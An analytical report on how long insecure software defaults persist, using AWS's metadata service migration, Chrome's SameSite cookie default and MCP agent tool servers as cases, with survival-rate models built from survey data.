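# How long insecure defaults last in agent tool protocols, and what changes them

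## Insecure defaults and how their survival is measured

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to files, databases and online services. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024) explains that every new data source had previously needed its own custom connection. In 2025 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software development kits (SDKs) close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post. Most developers use an SDK as the library for building a client or server, and they usually keep its default settings.

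Several of MCP's original settings left systems open to known attacks unless someone changed them. Older technologies had insecure defaults too, and four have records long enough to measure how long those defaults lasted: Amazon's cloud metadata service, which gives credentials to programs running on rented servers; browser cookies; TLS, which encrypts web traffic; and the defences against DNS rebinding, an attack that lets a web page reach services on a visitor's own machine or network.

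### How MCP connects a model to a tool

The user sees only the host, which is the AI application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The host runs a separate client, a small connector, for each server it connects to. Servers are the programs that offer the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) leaves consent, permissions and the full conversation with the host, so that each server receives only the context it needs.

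Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard transports for messages. Under stdio, the client launches the server as a program on the same machine and the two exchange lines of text. Under Streamable HTTP, the server sits at a web address and each message is a web request. An older web method, SSE, remains for compatibility. A stranger on the internet cannot reach a stdio server directly, but a web server will answer anyone who finds its address unless it checks who sent the request.

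A tool call is a message with the name of a function and the values to run it on. The sample in the July 2026 release post calls a tool named "search" to look up otters. The server runs the function with whatever powers it has and returns the result to the model. Those powers can be large. In the same post, a manager at the database company Supabase mentions creating a new project that costs money and running a query that deletes data. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, developers should treat tools as arbitrary code execution, and hosts must get the user's consent before any call. The specification also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Safety therefore depends heavily on how developers and users have set up the host, the SDK and the server.

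The simplest way for a server on the web to identify its callers is a static key, a long secret string that someone copies into the client's settings. It works for whoever holds it, often until someone revokes it. With OAuth, the user logs in at the service that holds the account and agrees to the access. An authorization server then issues a token, which the client presents to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, so the user never gives the client a password. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, note that static keys suit a single user who sets things up by hand but offer no standard way to handle login, consent and account linking across many clients. MCP leaves the choice to the developer, and its documentation describes authorization as optional, though "strongly recommended" for servers that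 handle a user's own data.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes two other agent protocols. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different makers can find one another and delegate tasks. The Agent Payments Protocol adds payment authorization to A2A.

### From available to removed

*CWE-1188*, an entry in MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes an insecure default that the maker intends the installer or administrator to change. The entry gives the usual cause as developers leaving a product as open and easy to use as possible, on the assumption that the administrator can or should tighten it later. A slightly wider definition is a setting that leaves a system open to a known attack unless somebody changes it. This suits agent protocols better because their makers did not always expect anyone to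 change the defaults. In one example from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a single security researcher's survey of internet-facing MCP servers, the easiest way to set up a new server put it on the web with no authentication.

Administrators rarely tighten insecure defaults later. Microsoft's Azure cloud creates its AI service resources with long-lived keys already generated. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (September 2026), which draws on thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products, found that 97% of Azure organisations had left this default unchanged. On Amazon's Bedrock, which does not create such keys by default, 17% of organisations used them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first counts keys that exist and the second counts keys in use, and the two clouds may attract different customers.

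A migration away from an insecure default has four stages:

- **Available:** the safe option exists, and anyone who wants it can switch it on.
- **Default:** new systems start with it.
- **Enforced:** systems refuse the unsafe option.
- **Removed:** the unsafe option no longer exists.

A flaw reported to "have a fix" has usually reached only the first stage. Systems already running have not changed at that point, and years can pass before they do. Amazon offers short-lived credentials as an alternative to permanent access keys, yet Datadog found that the share of Amazon cloud users with keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

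Insecure defaults last partly because few people reconfigure a system that works. Much of the remaining delay comes from compatibility. Clients that reject the old behaviour cannot work with servers that have not upgraded, and vice versa, so developers on each side have reason to wait for the other. Protocol designers ease this problem with fallback rules, as MCP's do for earlier revisions, but the fallback removes the pressure to upgrade.

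MCP first deprecated SSE in March 2025, in favour of Streamable HTTP. Sixteen months later, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) placed it under a new lifecycle policy with three states, Active, Deprecated and Removed, and generally at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. The Model Context Protocol (2026) registry of deprecated features listed no removals under that policy. These states describe only the text of the standard, so a server installed in early 2025 and never updated still uses SSE.

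### Stock, flow and half-life

The stock is all the systems running now, and the flow is the systems people create in a given period. A new default changes the flow immediately but changes the stock only as new systems replace old ones. A survey of new installations and a survey of all online systems can therefore find very different rates of insecure defaults in the same month.

To put a speed on the change in the stock, suppose that in every period the same fraction of the remaining insecure systems becomes secure or disappears. That fraction, as a continuous rate, is the hazard rate h. The insecure share I then falls along an exponential curve, and two surveys are enough to find the rate:

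h = ln(I1/I2) / (t2 − t1)

Here I1 and I2 are the insecure shares at times t1 and t2. The half-life, the time until half of the insecure systems are gone, is (ln 2)/h, or about 0.69/h.

In Datadog's data, the share of organisations where people still logged in to Amazon's console with long-lived user credentials was 45% in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Over the two years, the formula gives h = ln(45/37)/2, or about 0.098 a year, and a half-life of about seven years. The yearly rate rises from 0.093 to 0.103, but rounding in the published percentages could explain the whole difference. Software is patched much faster. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) starts from the finding that, for about half of all vulnerabilities, half the patches are in place within about 100 days, and derives a rate of 1/144 per day, the same as the formula gives.

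The exponential curve's weak point is its assumption of a constant hazard. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a study of how the risk of attack changes as a vulnerability ages, compares the exponential curve with the Weibull distribution, whose extra parameter k lets the hazard fall with age (k below 1) or rise with it (k above 1). The same mathematics applies to repairs. For insecure defaults, a falling hazard seems more likely, because attentive operators switch early and the remaining systems belong to people who do not read security notices. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern for software vulnerabilities, where the time they stay open has a heavy tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A half-life estimated from the first few years of a migration is therefore a poor guide to when the last tenth of insecure defaults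 will disappear. A deadline can instead raise the hazard late in the migration, which is a reason to calculate h separately for each interval between surveys.

Both surveys must also cover the same kind of population. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, nearly 70% of 7,973 remote MCP servers lacked OAuth; Padilla put the figure at 91.8% of 414 servers. Padilla's sample probably leans towards open servers, because it included only those that responded to a full set of tests and excluded others, including some that rejected the scanner at once. The two figures therefore can't establish a trend, although putting them into the formula would give a rapid decline in MCP security.

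There is a further catch. A falling insecure share can mean that operators are repairing old systems, or only that new and safer ones are diluting them. A simple stock model separates the two. Let f be the insecure share of new systems, a the number of new systems per year as a fraction of the stock, and r the rate at which operators fix insecure systems in place. If operators retire secure and insecure systems at the same rate, retirement does not alter the share, and the change per year is:

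dI/dt = a(f − I) − rI

The first term moves the share in the stock towards the share in the flow, and the second represents repair. With f, a and r fixed, the share in the stock settles at af/(a + r), and its distance from that value shrinks at the rate a + r. When a is much larger than r, that value is close to f, so with fast turnover the stock soon resembles the flow. Growth has the same effect, because a counts new arrivals whether or not they replace anything.

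An invented example shows how much turnover matters. Take 1,000 servers, a number that stays constant, of which 800 are insecure. Operators fix insecure ones at a rate of 5% a year. Developers either leave the default alone, so that 80% of new servers are insecure, or change it, so that 10% are. The insecure share after three years is then:

| | Default unchanged | Default changed |
|---|---|---|
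| Slow turnover (100 new servers a year) | 70% | 53% |
| Fast turnover (2,000 new servers a year) | 78% | 10% |

A better default takes years to noticeably reduce the share of insecure servers when turnover is slow. When turnover is fast, it accounts for almost all of the reduction, and repairs alone barely lower the share because new insecure servers arrive faster than anyone can fix the old ones. The hazard h can also overstate how quickly operators fix servers. In this example, two surveys of the slow population after the default changed, one finding 80% insecure and the other 53%, would give an h of about 0.14 a year, more than twice the actual repair rate.

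Internet-facing MCP servers seem to turn over quickly. Padilla confirmed 464 of them on 21 July 2026. Three days later, 193 no longer responded and the scan had found 25 new ones. This implies a half-life of under four days, which is almost certainly too short as a measure of real retirement. A laptop that goes offline counts as a departure, and the scans' coverage was still changing, since they had found only 72 servers on 15 July and 140 on 18 July. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical, only 9 had gone, or 22% against 42% overall. If dangerous servers last longer than the rest, the servers online as a whole will stay less secure than newly added ones, even when turnover is quick. Internet scans also can't detect stdio servers on people's own machines, where turnover may be quite different.

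### Four levers

Four kinds of pressure, or levers, can move a default. They press on different parts of the stock model.

A breaking change is a revision that stops software built for the old behaviour from working until someone alters it. It reaches old systems as well as new ones if the software around them upgrades. A vendor mandate is a requirement from a company that controls access to users, such as a browser maker, cloud provider or app directory. Owners of existing systems must comply or lose access to those users. An incident is a breach or public attack that alarms people into acting. It should raise the repair rate r, though perhaps only while the memory is fresh. Regulation is a law that requires or forbids a setting. If it binds only products sold after a certain date, it first affects the flow of new systems.

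Attributing a change to one lever is much harder than defining the lever. The levers overlap in time, and one often sets off another. For example, a breach can lead a vendor to make a demand in the form of a breaking change, and a law can arrive during the migration. MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 contained breaking changes, the four main SDKs adopted it the same day, and Amazon and Cloudflare announced support in the release post. An operator who moved to the new version that autumn may have been responding to any of these.

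Each case also happened only once, so nobody can observe how long the old default for browser cookies, for example, would have lasted without the browser makers' deadlines. The remaining evidence is whether the hazard rate jumped when a lever began to act and how, within a single case, the systems it reached compare with those it did not, such as accounts older than a new default. The date of even a clear jump can be misleading, because operators who know that a deadline is coming tend to move before it.

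## Amazon's cloud metadata service

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out virtual machines, called instances, through a service named EC2. Software on an instance can query a metadata service at a fixed local address for details such as the disk image the machine started from, its network settings and any start-up data the customer supplied. If the customer has given the instance a role, meaning a set of permissions on other Amazon services, any program on the machine can also get temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service.

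Amazon introduced the service more than ten years before 2019. It was an improvement because developers no longer had to write keys into their programs or copy them to each machine, as AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains. The original version, IMDSv1, answers any simple web request. It is protected by an address that only software on the instance can reach.

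### Request forgery and the session token

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) gets around that protection. Many web applications fetch addresses for their users, for example to import a picture or preview a link. If the application doesn't check where an address leads, an outsider can make it send a request to an internal system and pass back the reply. On EC2 that system can be the metadata service, and the reply can include the role's credentials, which give the attacker the same access as the role. In Datadog's 2024 data, fewer than 1% of instances had administrator privileges, but over 18% had excessive permissions, such as being able to list and read every storage bucket in the account. The same flaw can occur in any program that fetches addresses for strangers, including some MCP servers.

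In version 2 of the service, IMDSv2, a program must first get a secret token by sending a PUT request, a type of web request that normally uploads data. It must then attach the token to every later request. The token lasts up to six hours and works only from the instance that obtained it. Up-to-date AWS software kits handle these steps for developers.

An attacker exploiting SSRF can usually choose the address but can't change the application's request to a PUT, collect the token and attach it to another request. AWS analysed real vulnerabilities and found that requiring this combination stopped the vast majority of them. Requiring a fixed header, a label sent with the request, would have been simpler, but AWS considered it weaker because many SSRF flaws also let the attacker set headers.

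The service also refuses to issue a token if the request has the header that proxies normally add when they forward traffic. By default, it limits the reply containing the token to one network hop, so a machine misconfigured as a router will discard the reply instead of forwarding it. That limit causes trouble for containers, isolated packages of software that can sit one hop further from the service, so AWS recommends a limit of two for them.

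IMDSv2 does little against malicious code already running on the instance, because that code can request a token like any other program. This matters more than it did in 2019. The November 2026 edition of Datadog's survey describes Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through hijacked software packages and looks for credentials in the metadata service, among other places.

An instance that accepts both versions gains little from version 2, since an attacker can use version 1. The insecure default here is therefore to keep accepting version 1. An instance enforces version 2 when it refuses requests without a token.

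### Capital One and the 2019 release

In 2019 an attacker used the metadata service to break into the US bank Capital One. Assure IT's *AWS Metadata Endpoint*, a blog post based on reporting by the journalist Brian Krebs, describes an SSRF vulnerability that yielded the instance's temporary credentials. Those credentials gave access to other Capital One systems in the cloud, and the breach compromised over 100 million credit card applications. PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* links the breach to a misconfigured web application firewall, a filter in front of a website. The two accounts are compatible because a firewall that forwards an outsider's request to an internal address has the same effect as an SSRF vulnerability in an application.

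AWS released IMDSv2 on 19 November 2019, according to its *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019), a few months after the Capital One breach became public. The breach probably hastened the release, but the timing alone can't establish that. The launch post covers both misconfigured firewalls and SSRF without mentioning Capital One. In it, AWS calls version 1 "fully secure" and promises to keep supporting it. The work may also have started before the breach, since a new protocol with support across Amazon's software kits takes time to build. The danger was already known. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) quotes a letter in which US Senator Ron Wyden told Amazon that experts had warned about SSRF for years.

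The breach had much less effect on customers' settings, even though it was well publicised and the fix was free. In September 2022, almost three years after the release, Datadog found that 93% of instances still did not enforce version 2. Of the organisations that used EC2, 95% had at least one such instance. Datadog blamed the lack of a secure default.

### From an option to a partial default

AWS then began to change the default for each way of launching an instance, one at a time. Most of the dates below come from the migration plan in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023).

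| Date | Step | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | AWS releases version 2; instances accept both versions | Instances whose owners switch version 1 off |
| February 2020 | AWS starts checking that new marketplace and partner products support version 2 | Software sellers |
| Late 2022 | Makers of disk images can flag an image as version 2 only | New instances from flagged images |
| March 2023 | Amazon Linux 2023 uses version 2 by default | New instances running that system |
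| November 2023 | The web console's Quick Start launches use version 2 only | New instances from that screen |
| March 2024 | Customers can make version 2 only their own default | New instances in accounts that opt in |
| Mid-2024 | Newly released instance types use version 2 only by default | New instances of those types |
| Later | Customers can block launches that would accept version 1 | New instances in accounts that opt in |

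The marketplace check was a mild vendor mandate, since sellers had to support version 2 but could still accept version 1. It still helped with compatibility, and when AWS changed the console in November 2023, every Amazon and partner image on the Quick Start screen already worked with version 2.

Other image makers had to make the change themselves. A Fedora Project proposal for its Linux system notes that an ordinary image launches with both versions enabled, and recommends adding the version 2 flag from Fedora 39 onwards. A customer who launched an older image through a script, without specifying a version, got neither the Fedora change nor the console's new default.

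AWS (2024) announced the March 2024 setting as a default for the whole account, but customers must enable it separately in each AWS region, or geographic area. A Datadog researcher pointed out on christophetd.fr (2024) that this makes the name "account level" misleading. The setting does not change existing instances, and anyone launching a new one can override it.

Every change of default after 2019 affected only new instances. Owners could update a running instance with a single setting, which takes effect immediately without a restart, but AWS did not change existing instances for them.

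### What is still optional in late 2026

Version 1 remains available, and some launches still allow it by default. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* gives the order of precedence for settings: the launch request, then the account's default, then the flag on the disk image. A launch request that explicitly allows version 1 therefore overrides a safer account default or image. If none of the three specifies a version, the new instance accepts both versions.

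Account-level enforcement closes that gap for customers who turn it on. According to AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*, an account with enforcement can launch only instances that require version 2, whatever the image or launch request specifies. Customers set enforcement region by region or use a central policy to cover many accounts and regions. According to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, existing instances that accept version 1 continue to do so under enforcement, but those that already require version 2 can't go back to accepting version 1.

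Version 2, the safe option, has been available to everyone for seven years. It is the default for some launches and is enforced where customers have chosen to require it, but AWS has not removed version 1.

Enforcement can still break things. In November 2026 KBY Technologies' *Enforcing IMDSv2 Across the AWS Account Stops GitLab Runner's Docker Machine Executor* described a tool that creates temporary EC2 machines to build and test software. Unless its owner changes two options, the tool explicitly requests that version 1 be allowed on every machine it launches. With only a safer account default, the launches succeed because the request overrides the default, so the customer may conclude that enforcement is safe. Once enforcement is on, every new launch fails, but existing machines keep taking jobs until they have been idle long enough for the tool to delete them. Capacity falls over several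 hours, and by then the cause is hard to spot. GitLab has deprecated the tool and plans to remove it in May 2027.

### How quickly instances changed

Datadog has the best public record of the migration. Its 2022 survey implies that 7% of instances enforced version 2. Datadog (2023) confirmed that figure and reported a rise to 21%. The share was 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) put it at one in two. The November 2026 edition does not report this share.

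These figures all describe Datadog's customers, who may be more careful than the average AWS user. The sample also changed, from just over 600 organisations in 2022, all users of Datadog's cloud security product, to thousands of organisations using a wider mix of products by 2024. Small differences between years therefore mean little.

The insecure share is whatever remains after subtracting the enforcing share from 100%. Before the release of version 2 no instance could enforce it, so the series can start at 100% in November 2019. Applying the hazard formula to each interval, and treating the later surveys as a year apart, gives:

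| Interval | Insecure share | Hazard rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to September 2022 | 100% to 93% | 0.026 | 27 years |
| 2022 to 2023 | 93% to 79% | 0.16 | 4.2 years |
| 2023 to 2024 | 79% to 68% | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| 2024 to 2025 | 68% to about 50% | 0.31 | 2.3 years |

The rate was very low while version 2 was optional. It rose about sixfold in the period when AWS introduced the image flag and Amazon Linux 2023, then doubled once the console default and the account setting had been in place for a full year. The 2025 figure of "one in two" is rounded, but any insecure share from 45% to 55% would give a rate between 0.41 and 0.21, which is still above the previous year's rate.

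This is the opposite of the usual worry that a migration slows once the attentive operators have finished. In Datadog's 2024 edition, the cloud security specialist Houston Hopkins expected enforcement to plateau soon. It hadn't by 2025, and there is no 2026 figure to show whether it has since.

The timing suggests that the defaults were the main cause, but awareness of the problem was also growing, and Datadog credits both. It is hard to say how much each of AWS's changes contributed because their effects overlapped. AWS introduced the console default eight months after the Amazon Linux default, and both were still spreading through the stock of instances during the 2024 survey.

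### Large fleets and old machines

Datadog also reported that in 2024 organisations enforced version 2 on an average of 47% of their instances, compared with 32% of all instances. The average counts every organisation equally, however many instances it has. Suppose one company enforces version 2 on 80 of its 100 instances and another on 180 of its 900. The average of the two companies is 50%, but only 26% of their combined instances enforce version 2. The gap between Datadog's figures implies that organisations with large fleets enforced version 2 less often than those with small ones.

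The average share of instances on which an organisation enforced version 2 rose from 25% in 2023 to 47% a year later. The share without enforcement therefore fell from 75% to 53%, a hazard rate of 0.35 per year and a half-life of two years. The half-life across all instances was 4.6 years, so the organisation average makes the migration look more than twice as fast. That average is also a slightly misleading guide to the typical organisation, since 22% enforced version 2 on none of their instances and 23% on all of them.

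Age made an even larger difference. Of running instances less than two weeks old, 42% enforced version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. This is consistent with the defaults causing most of the adoption, since they applied only to new machines. It isn't conclusive, because organisations that rebuild their machines often may also be better at security.

The split also helps to explain why progress was slow before 2025. Old machines were part of the problem, but probably not the largest part. If instances between two weeks and a year old enforced version 2 no more often than the newest ones, the overall figure of 32% means that at most 31% of all instances were over a year old, so turnover was fairly quick. But 58% of the newest instances still accepted version 1 nearly a year after the console change, so replacing every old machine with one like these would have left 58%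 of the stock insecure. For the insecure share to fall to about 50% by 2025, new launches must have become safer, or owners must have fixed machines already running.

When Datadog surveyed instances around September 2023, 21% enforced version 2. In September 2024, only 10% of instances more than a year old did, and these were what remained of the earlier stock. Owners are unlikely to have switched protection off on that scale, so the protected instances must have been retired faster than the rest. If no insecure instances were repaired, an insecure instance would have had to be about 2.4 times as likely as a protected one to stay in service for the year, and any repairs would make the ratio higher. Changes in Datadog's customer base could account for some of this. But companies may plausibly set up short-lived machines from recent, safer templates and leave their oldest servers running untouched.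 The simple stock model assumes that secure and insecure systems retire at the same rate, which would make it too optimistic about the old servers here.

### Why owners left the setting alone

Most of the insecure instances did not need version 1. Datadog found from activity logs in AWS accounts that 70% of instances had used only version 2 in the previous two weeks, so their owners could have enforced it without breaking anything. Just 32% of instances did enforce it, which means about 38% were open to a known attack because they still allowed version 1, even though they were not using it.

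The true number was probably somewhat lower. A two-week window can miss a script that runs once a month. The logs also show which version supplied the credentials for a call to an AWS service, so they can miss a program that uses version 1 only for other purposes, such as looking up the machine's network settings. Even so, for a large share of the machines, the obstacle was the owner's lack of attention or confidence rather than incompatible software.

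Large companies have to do a lot of work before they can be confident that nothing still depends on version 1. Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) divides the work into finding the programs that still use version 1, working out which team owns each one, updating and redeploying them, and only then enforcing version 2. AWS has provided a count of version 1 requests for each instance since 2019, but on a machine with many containers the count doesn't show which container made them. A more detailed AWS tool does identify the program, but it has to be installed across the whole fleet. Finding the owner can mean tracing a program back through the company's build systems to whoever last changed the code. This may be why large fleets lagged, since one forgotten program can delay enforcement for everything around it.

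By 2024, according to Datadog, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure both enforced comparable protections by default rather than leaving this job to customers. Amazon's migration was difficult mostly because it added the protection to a service that customers had already been building on for a decade.

### The comparison with storage buckets

Amazon and Microsoft changed the defaults for cloud storage more abruptly than Amazon changed those for its metadata service. Customers keep files in containers, which Amazon calls buckets, and a mistaken setting can open one to anyone on the internet. Both companies offer a block on public access that overrides such mistakes. Amazon began applying it to all new buckets in April 2023, and Microsoft to new storage accounts after November 2023. The metadata default, by contrast, depended on how the customer launched the machine.

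In Datadog's data, the share of Amazon buckets with the block rose from 73% in 2023 to 79% in 2024. The unblocked share fell from 27% to 21%, a hazard rate of 0.25 and a half-life of 2.8 years. The hazard rate for instances over the same year was lower, at 0.15. On Azure, 42% of storage containers were in accounts with the block by September 2024, less than a year after Microsoft's change.

By 2025 adoption of these blocks was levelling off, as Tafani-Dereeper reported, while enforcement of IMDSv2 was still climbing. Amazon's new default covers every new bucket but not those created before April 2023. It brought early gains, which then slowed because companies replace servers routinely but may keep the data in a bucket for many years.

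The share of Amazon buckets that were effectively public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%, even as the block spread to another 6% of buckets. Most of the buckets that gained the block would presumably have stayed private anyway, and some owners leave a bucket public on purpose, for instance to serve images for a website. On Azure, the public share fell from 5% to 2.6%, but the published figures don't show whether this was because owners made old containers private or because they added new private ones.

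## Browser cookies and the SameSite default

Amazon's new defaults applied only to new machines. In 2020 Google changed a default that affected both old and new websites, because the setting was in its Chrome browser, not on the websites' servers.

Cookies are short pieces of text that a website asks the browser to store. The browser sends them back with every later request to that site, which is how most sites recognise a user who has already logged in. From the mid-1990s until 2020, browsers normally did this even when the request came from a page on another site.

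### Cross-site request forgery

Suppose someone logged in to their bank opens a malicious page in another tab. The page can make the browser send the bank a request, such as an order to transfer money. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the order appears to come from the customer, and an unprotected bank will carry it out. This attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF). It resembles the server-side request forgery that exposed Capital One, except that the attacker makes the visitor's browser, rather than a server, send the request. Compagna, Jonker and colleagues, in *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies*, trace public knowledge of CSRF to at least 2001.

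A website can defend itself by putting a secret value, an anti-forgery token, in each of its forms and rejecting any request that arrives without it. This works well, but every site has to build it for itself. The SameSite attribute moves part of the job to the browser. It is a label on the cookie with three possible values, which determine when the browser withholds the cookie from a request that starts on another site:

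| Request from another site | None | Lax | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| User follows a link to the bank | Cookie sent | Cookie sent | Cookie withheld |
| Page submits a form to the bank by POST | Cookie sent | Cookie withheld | Cookie withheld |
| Page loads an image or frame from the bank | Cookie sent | Cookie withheld | Cookie withheld |

Under None, the browser sends the forged transfer request with the customer's cookie, and the money leaves the account. Under Lax, the browser still sends the request but leaves out the cookie, because the request is a POST, the type that web forms normally use to change something. Without the cookie, the bank's site asks for a login. Strict also blocks the transfer, but unlike Lax, it leaves out the cookie even when the customer follows an ordinary link to the bank from another site, so the page opens as if they weren't logged in.

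That inconvenience probably explains why few sites use Strict. *The State of the SameSite* (Khodayari and Pellegrino, 2022) found it on 1,854 sites, compared with 61,002 that had explicitly chosen Lax.

Before 2020, browsers treated a cookie with no SameSite attribute as SameSite=None. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, wrote in their proposal to change this default that website developers were "vulnerable to CSRF attacks by default".

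### Chrome's rollout

Chrome 51 introduced the SameSite attribute in April 2016 without changing the default. In May 2019, Google announced that Chrome would treat cookies without the attribute as Lax, and hoped to make the change in Chrome 77 that September. Reviewers within the Chromium project wanted better evidence that it wouldn't break the web. They were also worried about a bug in Apple's Safari, which treated None as Strict. A site that set a cookie to None to keep it working in Chrome would have lost it in Safari. Apple fixed the bug in that autumn's system updates, but older iPhones couldn't install them, so sites that still supported those phones had to send different values to different browsers.

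Chrome 77 only showed warnings in the developer console. Over the next few months, the Chromium team turned on the new SameSite default for half the users of Chrome's test versions. Page loads fell by 3%, but failed logins did not change significantly. The team also tested close to 400 sites by hand and found breakage on fewer than 15. It got in touch with more than 80 of the 100 sites with the most cookies that would be affected.

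The share of cookies with an explicit SameSite label rose from 6% in October 2019 to 13% shortly before the default changed. Cookies labelled None made up 10% of all cookies and those labelled Lax made up 3%, so the approaching deadline mainly led website owners to keep the old behaviour where they needed it.

Google released Chrome 80 on 4 February 2020 and began turning on the Lax default for a small share of its users in the week of 17 February. It reversed the change on 3 April because of COVID-19. Schuh (2020) wrote in *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* that most of the web was ready but that Google wanted banking, online groceries, government services and healthcare to stay stable. Schuh (2020) then wrote in *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* that the rollout would restart on 14 July for everyone on Chrome 80 or later. By 11 August it had reached all of those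 users, as Compagna and colleagues report, and Microsoft's Edge, which uses the same code, followed in October.

Google could stop and restart the change because it controls a setting in browsers that people have already installed, but protocol designers have no such control over the software that implements their protocol.

The safe option took about four years to go from available to default, and it is still not mandatory. A site can choose SameSite=None if it also marks the cookie Secure, which restricts the cookie to encrypted connections.

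### Sites whose owners did nothing

Khodayari and Pellegrino measured how site owners responded. They retrieved the headers that the Internet Archive had saved for the 500,000 most popular websites, at three-month intervals from June 2019 to March 2021. Headers are the part of a site's reply that contains its cookies and their labels. The number of sites that set a SameSite policy rose by 203.54% around the first enforcement date, in February 2020, and by 18.95% around the second, in July, after which growth slowed.

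Even after those jumps, only 18.94% of the roughly 430,000 sites with usable records set any of the three values. About 3.7% of all 500,000 sites chose None, rising to 18% among the 1,000 most popular, where it was the most common choice. Popular sites are more likely to have advertising, logins or embedded content that needs cross-site cookies.

The other 80.7%, or 347,251 sites, did not set a SameSite attribute, and Chrome treated their cookies as Lax from then on. This protected sites even if their owners had never heard of the change, whereas owners on Amazon's cloud kept the insecure setting unless they changed it themselves.

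Compagna and colleagues followed 3,534 of the most popular sites more closely, scanning them seven times between January and March 2020. Only about 10% changed their approach during the switch. For first-party cookies, which belong to the site the user is visiting, the most common reaction was to disable the protection on some cookies. For third-party cookies, which belong to other sites such as advertisers, the most common reaction was to disable it on all cookies.

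The same scans show roughly how fast exposure fell before and after Chrome changed its default. In January 2020, 96% of first-party cookies had no label. If all first-party cookies were insecure in April 2016, the hazard rate while SameSite was optional was at most 0.011 a year, a half-life of more than 60 years. In late March, 96% of first-party cookies had either no label or one of the two protective labels, so Chrome's new default would leave only about 4% exposed. If the mix stayed the same until August, the exposed share fell from 96% to 4% in under six months, a half-life of between five and six weeks, including the pause for COVID-19.

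These half-lives shouldn't be taken too literally. The fall did not follow an exponential curve, because Google decided how quickly to extend the default. The default also applied only to people using Chrome and related browsers, and many cookies store things like language settings, which their owners had little reason to protect. Still, the gap between the two rates is far too large for these problems to explain.

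### What the switch broke

To find out what stopped working, Khodayari and Pellegrino created accounts on 211 of the 500 most popular sites and collected requests that sent unlabelled cookies to other sites. They randomly picked three requests from each site, 633 in all, and worked out by hand what each one did. They did this before the July 2020 restart, then checked the requests again in February 2021 in a version of Chrome with the new default.

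Of the 633 functions, 120 (about 19%) no longer worked. Advertising and user tracking accounted for 77.5% of the failures. Only one of 81 requests for single sign-on, which lets people log in to many sites with one account, still failed. Seven months after the restart, companies had repaired nearly all the logins, but a quarter of the advertising requests still failed. Visitors probably noticed much less breakage than the overall figure suggests.

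The logins kept working partly because Chrome weakened the new default for them. In July 2019 a Microsoft engineer told the Chromium team that the change broke many sites that used Microsoft's login services. Such a site sets a cookie, sends the user to Microsoft to log in, and needs that cookie when the user returns. But Microsoft's service returned the user with a POST request, so under Lax the browser would not send the cookie. The site would treat the login as failed and retry it, leaving the user in a loop. Microsoft couldn't fix this centrally, because each site had to change its own cookies.

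Chrome responded with an exception known as Lax+POST. For the first two minutes after a site sets an unlabelled cookie, Chrome also sends it with POST requests that take the user to that site from another one. The Chromium team described the exception as temporary. It leaves sites open to forged requests for a short time after each login, and some login services can restart that period by signing a returning user in again without asking. Khodayari and Pellegrino found six services that did so, including Google's and Facebook's, and 4,935 of the top 10,000 sites used at least one of them. A site that labels its cookies Lax avoids the problem, because the exception covers only unlabelled cookies.

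Lax has another weakness that doesn't depend on the exception. It lets cookies through when the user follows a link, which sends a GET request, on the assumption that GET requests only read information. Many sites don't follow that convention. On the 1,000 most popular sites, Khodayari and Pellegrino identified 6,951 requests that changed something on the server, and 721 of them used GET. Most of these had a working defence of their own, and the researchers could forge seven of the 264 they tested. The true risk may be higher, because they found these requests by looking for forms with an anti-forgery token and so missed forms with no protection.

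Web developers usually build on a framework, ready-made software that handles routine jobs such as setting cookies, and the framework can also undo a browser's safe default. Khodayari and Pellegrino examined 25 popular frameworks and found that six labelled cookies None unless the developer specified otherwise. Seven labelled them Lax or Strict, and the remaining twelve added no label, so the browser's default applied. A developer using one of the six could lose Chrome's protection without choosing to.

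### Firefox and Safari

Mozilla planned to make the same change in Firefox. Its *Changes to SameSite Cookie Behavior* (2020) urged developers to test their sites and noted that Firefox also had the two-minute exception. Mozilla turned on the Lax default in Firefox 96 but soon restricted it to test versions again. In 2024, Mozilla closed baku's *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, the entry for this task in its public bug tracker, without making the change.

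Mozilla engineer Frederik Braun explained, in a comment republished by Willison (2024), that the new default broke many websites without the two-minute exception, and that a site's cookie problems were hard to diagnose from the browser. With the exception, many of the attacks the default was supposed to prevent remained possible. Mozilla was already working on Total Cookie Protection, which Braun considered a better protection, and chose to concentrate on that.

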